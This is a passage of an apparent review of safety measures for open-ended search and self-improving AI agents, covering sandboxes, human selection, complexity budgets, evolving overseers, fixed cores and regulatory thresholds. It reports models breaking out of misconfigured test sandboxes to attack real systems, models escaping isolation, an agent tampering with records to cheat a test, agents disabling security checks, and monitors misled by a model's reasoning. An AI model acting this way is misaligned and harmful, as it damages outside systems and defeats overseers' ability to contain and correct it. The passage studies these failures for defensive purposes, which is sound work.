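The proposal builds on an earlier system that evolves images with MAP-Elites and an image classifier. Each of the classifier's categories is a niche, and the system keeps the highest-scoring image in each. The proposal divides these categories into wanted and unwanted ones, for example birds and spiders. The experimenter can choose which stored images reproduce most often, but must reach high scores for birds without ever producing a convincing spider. In a simpler version, novelty search must find as many different robot policies as possible without trying one that crashes into a wall.

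Ecoffet and colleagues describe the benchmark but give no results. They suggest exploiting the relationships between niches, perhaps by avoiding parents that are close in meaning to an unwanted category. The stepping-stone argument implies that this will often fail. Earle and colleagues compare two family trees that lead to a car. Human visitors got there through a face, an eye and a frog, while the model went through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. If cars were unwanted, a filter based on meaning could have stopped the model early but not the humans, because faces, eyes and frogs are not close in meaning to cars. One pair of examples can't establish a pattern, but it shows what the benchmark would test.

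The requirement never to find an unwanted solution is also very strict. Suppose a search proposes ten million candidates, of which 100 are unwanted. A filter that catches each unwanted candidate with 99% probability before anyone runs it still lets one through on average, and has only a 37% chance of catching them all. Raising the catch rate to 99.9% raises that chance to about 90%. Researchers could therefore learn more by reporting how many unwanted solutions the filter misses and how many wanted ones it rejects than by recording only success or failure.

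### Safety, speed and novelty

Sheth and colleagues argue that safety, speed (the rate at which a system generates results) and novelty (how original those results are) form a trilemma in which "improving performance along any two dimensions necessarily degrades the third". They call the trade-off structural but do not derive it from their definition of open-endedness or anything else.

Their main example is the software agent OpenClaw. It reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch, while its public collection of add-on skills grew to over 5,400. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the collection. The example shows that a fast-growing system can have poor security, but without a comparison to a slower-growing or better-checked collection, it doesn't show that the growth made the vulnerabilities unavoidable. The number of users is also a poor measure of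 how original the skills were.

A trade-off is certain only for a system that already does as well as possible, and few systems do. On the largest game maps, a search that steered invalid designs towards validity found valid maps sooner than ordinary novelty search, kept far more of them, and made them more varied. If validity stands in for safety, then speed, safety and variety all improved together.

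Better filters can ease the trade-off in the same way. A filter can err by missing dangerous candidates or by rejecting harmless ones. With a given filter, developers can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other, but a better filter can reduce both. In the example with three routes of 50 steps, lowering the chance of a mistaken ban at each step from 5% to 1% raises the chance that at least one route survives from 21% to 94%.

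There is still good reason to expect some conflict between safety constraints and open-ended search, because a filter learns from past candidates and is therefore likely to be least reliable on the most novel ones. Making it reliable again takes time, because people or programs have to study the new candidates. A system that produces novel results faster than they can study them will have to slow down, produce less novelty, or carry more risk.

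The argument that safety constraints defeat the purpose of open-ended search rests on the assumption that safety depends on recognizing dangerous candidates. It doesn't have to if a simulator limits what any candidate can do, as in POET. Sandboxes extend this approach to other systems, but this is harder when the results are useful only outside the sandbox.

### The view that constraints are futile

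Some people doubt that constraints can work at all. Ecoffet and colleagues trace this doubt to the unpredictability of complex systems. Sheth and colleagues describe a related view that safety mechanisms will be either ineffective or so restrictive that they destroy the benefits of open-endedness.

Sheth and colleagues reply that they don't want to constrain open-ended research broadly, and that finding risks early can prevent harm and excessive regulation later. They make a reasonable case for studying the risks, but they don't address the claim that constraints will fail.

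In the experiments, constraints did not always destroy the search, and sometimes they made it work. They were also effective in the narrow sense that the final populations contained many valid maps. But the rules were exact, and the programs could check them. The view that constraints are futile is more plausible when people can't define what they want to prevent, or can recognize it only after it has happened.

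Ecoffet and colleagues propose an experiment that would test the view more directly. Researchers would specify exactly what they want from a simulated world, then train a controller to choose incentives that produce it. If no controller could steer even a small world towards a precisely stated outcome, steering a larger one towards something as vague as safety would look hopeless. Success would show that control is possible in principle, but researchers would still have to work out how to state what people want.

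Ecoffet and colleagues also compare two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including discoveries that make weapons easier to build. In the other, a central agency decides what they study and restricts what they share, which greatly slows progress. Actual research is often between these extremes. For example, computer security researchers commonly try to disclose software flaws responsibly instead of publishing them at once, which limits one dangerous use of a discovery without restricting the research behind it.

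If developers cannot constrain a search whose products could do serious harm, they have a strong reason not to run it where those products can reach anyone. So the futility view, even if it is right about some system, doesn't justify running that system without constraints.

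## Safeguards placed around the search

Developers who fear that rules inside the search will block useful stepping stones can leave the search itself unrestricted and instead limit what its products can reach, how quickly they change, or which of them people allow to continue. Such safeguards don't require anyone to predict what the search will find, but researchers have tested few of them, and they have drawbacks of their own.

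### Sandboxes and time limits

A sandbox is a closed environment where a program can run without affecting the computer or network outside. Zhang and colleagues ran every agent of the Darwin Gödel Machine in one, with limited network access and a strict time limit. They ran hyperagents in containers with no general access to outside networks and with caps on memory and computing power. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a stricter version for a research agent that edits its own code. Each copy starts in a fresh container with the network off by default. The container holds no passwords, scoring code or hidden test data, so a candidate couldn't delete the answer files as the GenProg program did.

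Zhang and colleagues found no sign of harmful behaviour in the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents. This is little evidence of how strong the sandbox is, because the sandbox is tested only if an agent tries to escape.

A sandbox barely restricts a coding search, since compilers, tests and example projects all fit inside. Ren and colleagues report that developers of web and game-playing agents also rely on controlled environments, whose fidelity and cost help determine what the agents can improve at. An agent that develops medicines needs feedback that no sandbox can fully supply. Time limits also bias the search. Under a one-hour limit, an agent that needs 70 minutes to solve a problem scores the same as one that can't solve it, so the search may discard slow but thorough methods.

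A sandbox also works only if it is configured correctly. In September, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, which were evaluations rather than open-ended training. One outside partner had built all the tests. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

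Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. Open-ended training creates more opportunities for isolation mistakes, especially if a language model keeps writing new environments. If each environment has a 1-in-1,000 chance of an open connection, the chance that at least one of 1,000 environments has an open connection is 63%. A second barrier with the same error rate would cut this to 0.1% if the two barriers fail independently. They may not, because a mistake in a shared template can open every environment made from it.

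Configuring a sandbox correctly isn't enough if the agent can break out of it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI had disclosed, nine days earlier, that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. Developers therefore need to retest a sandbox as agents get better at finding security flaws. Testers also sometimes give agents internet access deliberately. The UK AI Security Institute did so with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic, and the model took unauthorized actions there as well. AI companies quickly tightened containment after these incidents, but Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace.

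### Human selection and steering

People can also take part in the search. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that people could choose which agents reproduce, change the incentives during a run, stop a dangerous agent, or keep breeding the results afterwards. They cite experiments in which adding human selection to novelty search made the search more efficient. They propose similar experiments to test whether human input also makes what the search produces safer.

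Human attention limits how much of a search can be reviewed. Spending half an hour on each of the 80 agents from a Darwin Gödel Machine run would take one person a working week. FunSearch, which uses a language model to evolve programs, needed about a million iterations to discover a new rule for packing items into bins, according to Sheth and colleagues. Reviewing each iteration for one minute would take about eight years of full-time work.

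A learned preference model can extend human judgement to candidates that nobody has looked at. People compare pairs of behaviours, and a neural network learns a score r for each behaviour so that the probability of someone preferring A to B is 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)). Ecoffet and colleagues note that this has worked in ordinary reinforcement learning and ask whether it could guide open-ended evolution. However, a search for high scores also finds candidates that the model wrongly scores highly, like the uninterpretable patterns that filled part of the model-driven Picbreeder archives. As with any filter that learns from past candidates, the model would also need new human comparisons throughout the run.

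Monitors that use little compute can screen everything and pass on only the suspicious cases. When Anthropic looked for further incidents, a simple scan for signs of internet access reduced 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed without finding another case as serious. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four incidents because it overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access. Human reviewers can correct a screening system's mistakes only in the cases it passes on to them.

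Animal breeding shows how effective selection can be. A standard formula from genetics shows how 30 generations could be enough to tame foxes. In each generation, the average of a trait changes by R = h²S, where S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average and h² is the heritable share of the variation. If the parents in each generation are one standard deviation tamer than average and h² is 0.3, the average shifts by nine standard deviations over 30 generations, as long as the heritable variation lasts.

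The harm cane toads did in Australia is evidence about a different kind of intervention, since nobody controlled which toads reproduced after their release. The "killer bees" did come from a breeding programme, but some escaped the breeders' control and spread. These cases are compatible with the success of the foxes. People can shape organisms when they measure the right trait and control reproduction, but they often fail to predict what organisms will do in an ecosystem they don't control.

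The fox breeding therefore supports selecting agents inside a sandbox, while the toads are a reason not to release agents that can copy themselves. But the fox breeding offers only limited reassurance, because a breeder can judge tameness by approaching the animal, whereas an agent may behave well only under test conditions, as Ofria's digital organisms did.

### Records of descent

A search that keeps an archive can also record each agent's parent and the change that produced it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers can use such a record to trace a fault to the agent where it first appeared and go back to an earlier version. For hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues also released the prompts, tool calls, code changes and failures for outsiders to inspect. Keeping records doesn't restrict the search, but rolling back discards any useful discoveries that descend from the faulty agent.

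A record of code changes may not explain why those changes mattered. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, many later improvements built on agent number 24. The record shows what code that agent added, but the agent may have had many descendants partly because the system often chose it as a parent based on its score. To find out how much the new code itself contributed, researchers would have to continue the run twice from that point, once with the code and once without it.

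Sheth and colleagues also suggest requiring systems to leave readable reasoning. Anthropic had a detailed record of such reasoning for the cybersecurity incidents, but it was misleading. The models regularly described the internet as a simulation, so Anthropic concluded in July that they had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it had changed its view. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the record and made it clearer that the environment was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model's stated belief was therefore a poor explanation of its behaviour.

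*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey of agents that rewrite the software around their models, points out that an archive's stored scores still reflect the old safety rules after developers tighten them. Unsafe older agents can then remain eligible as parents until someone retests them.

### Budgets for complexity and novelty

Sheth and colleagues propose limiting how much each new product may differ from the last, or how much complexity it may add, so that people have time to understand it. For example, a coding agent might be allowed to change at most 1% of its code in one step. They do not report testing such a limit.

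A limit on the size of each step controls the speed of change but not its direction. If every step replaces a random 1% of the code, only about 37% of the original remains after 100 steps. Developers could prevent this by also limiting how much the code can differ from the last version that people reviewed.

Small changes can be dangerous too. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* describes how a few poisoned training tasks can lead an agent to write permanent rules that disable security checks, and such a rule may take only one line. Protection can also disappear gradually. If two checks block the same dangerous command, deleting one has no effect in any test, so a search that favours shorter code may delete it. A single further mistake could then remove the protection entirely. *Masked Erosion* (2026) examines how systems that accept changes by score accumulate such losses.

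*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) gives a mathematical argument for capping an agent's complexity. In standard learning theory, an agent with enough test data is guaranteed to do about as well on new cases as it did on the tests. The paper proves that this guarantee still holds when the agent modifies itself if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of everything the agent could turn itself into.

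The more programs an agent can choose from, the easier it is to find one that passes its tests by luck. Suppose an agent chooses among 2ᵇ possible programs by running them on n independent tests. A textbook bound gives 95% confidence that every program's test score is within √((b ln 2 + ln 40)/2n) of its true success rate. With 10,000 tests, this margin is 6 percentage points for b = 100 but 59 for b = 10,000. The paper's remedy is to accept a change only if it improves a validation score by a set amount and stays below a capacity limit.

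An agent that exceeds the limit may still perform well, because the theorem concerns guarantees that must hold for any distribution of data. Such guarantees also cover only what the tests measure, so a test of coding skill guarantees nothing about safety. In theory, a fixed cap also makes endless novelty impossible, since there are only finitely many programs of a given length. In practice, a budget would hinder the search much sooner, whenever a valuable redesign needed one large change with no working versions in between.

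### Overseers that evolve with the system

Safety tests might keep up with an open-ended system if the overseer also kept changing. Sheth and colleagues suggest training specialized overseers alongside the main system, perhaps through open-ended search. The main system would produce new agents while the overseers learned to recognize dangerous ones, and each would have to adapt to the other, much as the hiders and seekers did. The suggestion is still untested, and an overseer that mistook novelty for danger would reject the results the search is meant to find.

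Someone has to tell the overseer whether its judgments are right, and if another AI does this, that AI needs checking too. In their work on hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues describe the same regress for systems that improve other systems, where adding a higher level leaves the same problem at that level.

Extra levels of oversight can still help. If one overseer misses 10% of dangerous agents and a second independently misses 10% of those, only 1% get through. But if 5% of dangerous agents fool every overseer, perhaps because all the overseers use the same language model, adding more overseers cannot reduce the share that gets through below 5%.

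Anthropic's monitors did not evolve with the models, but they could still share a model's mistakes. In tests, new monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 attack because they relied on its reasoning that the environment was simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the same kinds of behaviour. Overseers that fail in different ways are therefore more useful than extra copies of one.

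The regress can end at something people have fixed. The Infinity Machine normally needs a person's approval before it uses a new evaluator. In autonomous mode, the evaluator must instead get known cases right and go through an adversarial audit, and a separate blind check must confirm the final result. The known cases are a weak point because they can't include a danger that nobody has seen.

### A part that cannot change

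Zhang and colleagues also suggest exploring an unmodifiable part of the Darwin Gödel Machine that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. The Infinity Machine has such a core. The core rejects any edit that changes even one byte of its own files, and it scores agents in a separate sandbox without relying on their reports. It also holds back any self-modification that raises the score by an unusually large amount until someone reviews it. If the Darwin Gödel Machine had kept its tool records in such a core, the agent that cheated on the hallucination test could not have altered them.

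A fixed core can enforce simple limits even on programs that nobody understands. Stopping a program after an hour takes only a clock. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* recommends a simple rule for permissions: no modified agent may have wider access to files, networks or other programs than its parent had. Under this rule, no descendant ever has wider access than the first agent. Halting an agent before it does harm is much harder, since a fixed test may not recognize a new kind of harm. A rule that flags large gains can also miss a trick that raises the score gradually.

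The core itself needs testing. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) objects to safety claims that rest on developers' evaluations of their own guardrails. Its method checks each safety rule by computer and includes deliberately broken models to show that the check can fail. The paper follows this process through six releases of one system. But the computer checks a model of the system, so it could miss a fault that the model leaves out.

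The search cannot improve the parts that developers fix. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that fixing how hyperagents are chosen and evaluated makes the experiments safer and more stable but limits self-modification. Their preliminary results suggest that a system could learn to choose parents for itself, so developers may have to decide whether the extra progress is worth giving up a fixed part of the search.

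### When to require stronger safeguards

A small maze experiment doesn't need the same precautions as a system that redesigns a leading language model, so someone has to decide where stricter rules begin. Most of this debate concerns *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI improves itself and the improved version makes further improvements. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), there are no agreed signals for when to monitor such systems more closely, coordinate a response or pause development. Researchers in the institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* plan to develop thresholds with companies, evaluators and governments. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development and which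 configurations call for stronger safeguards.

The institute expects self-improvement to build up through many advances, not one breakthrough. If so, a threshold needs to be based on something measurable, such as the share of research that an AI completes without help. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which is funding the work, expects self-improvement to compress years of development into days. If he is right, developers would have to set the threshold well below the point of danger, because even a weekly review could come too late.

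Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), a Chinese commentary, offers a more concrete scheme.

| What the AI does | What the scheme requires |
|---|---|
| Helps with ordinary research | Nothing extra |
| Optimizes automatically towards a fixed target | Isolation and logs |
| Proposes hypotheses and changes its own structure | Limits on resources and permissions, and outside tests |
| Does most of the research and development | A special licence and continuous audits |
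| Improves itself fully | No unsupervised development, the highest security, and joint international assessment |

The Darwin Gödel Machine is hard to place in this scheme. Its fixed benchmark would require only isolation and logs, but its agents also change their own structure, which would require outside tests. The commentary criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic for basing their proposals on capability and catastrophic risk without regulating the separate steps of the self-improvement loop. Regulators probably need to consider both the model's capability and the steps of the loop, since a loop that is harmless with a weak model may be dangerous with a strong one.

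Sheth and colleagues want policymakers to mandate audits of "sufficiently capable" open-ended systems, but do not define the term. Auditors could focus on the safeguards, because a sandbox or a fixed core should stay the same while the search runs, whereas findings about an agent can become outdated overnight. Auditors would still have to repeat the audit when agents became better at breaking out.

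An objection to all such rules is that early restrictions forgo benefits. Zhang and colleagues expect safe self-improvement to let society enjoy new technology much sooner. Sheth and colleagues argue for addressing risks early but don't estimate the benefits lost to delay. Suppose a safeguard delays benefits worth B a year by d years, and a disaster would cause a loss of L. The safeguard is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of disaster by more than Bd/L. If L equals 100 years of benefits, a one-month delay is justified if the safeguard lowers that probability by more than 1 in 1,200.

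Nobody can measure such a small change in probability. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that we lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. The formula still shows that the objection is much weaker against some safeguards than others. Logs, spending caps and inherited limits on permissions cause hardly any delay, while a slow licensing system could hold up harmless research for years. A developer who pauses alone may give up the benefits while a rival creates the same risk, which makes shared thresholds more attractive than unilateral ones.
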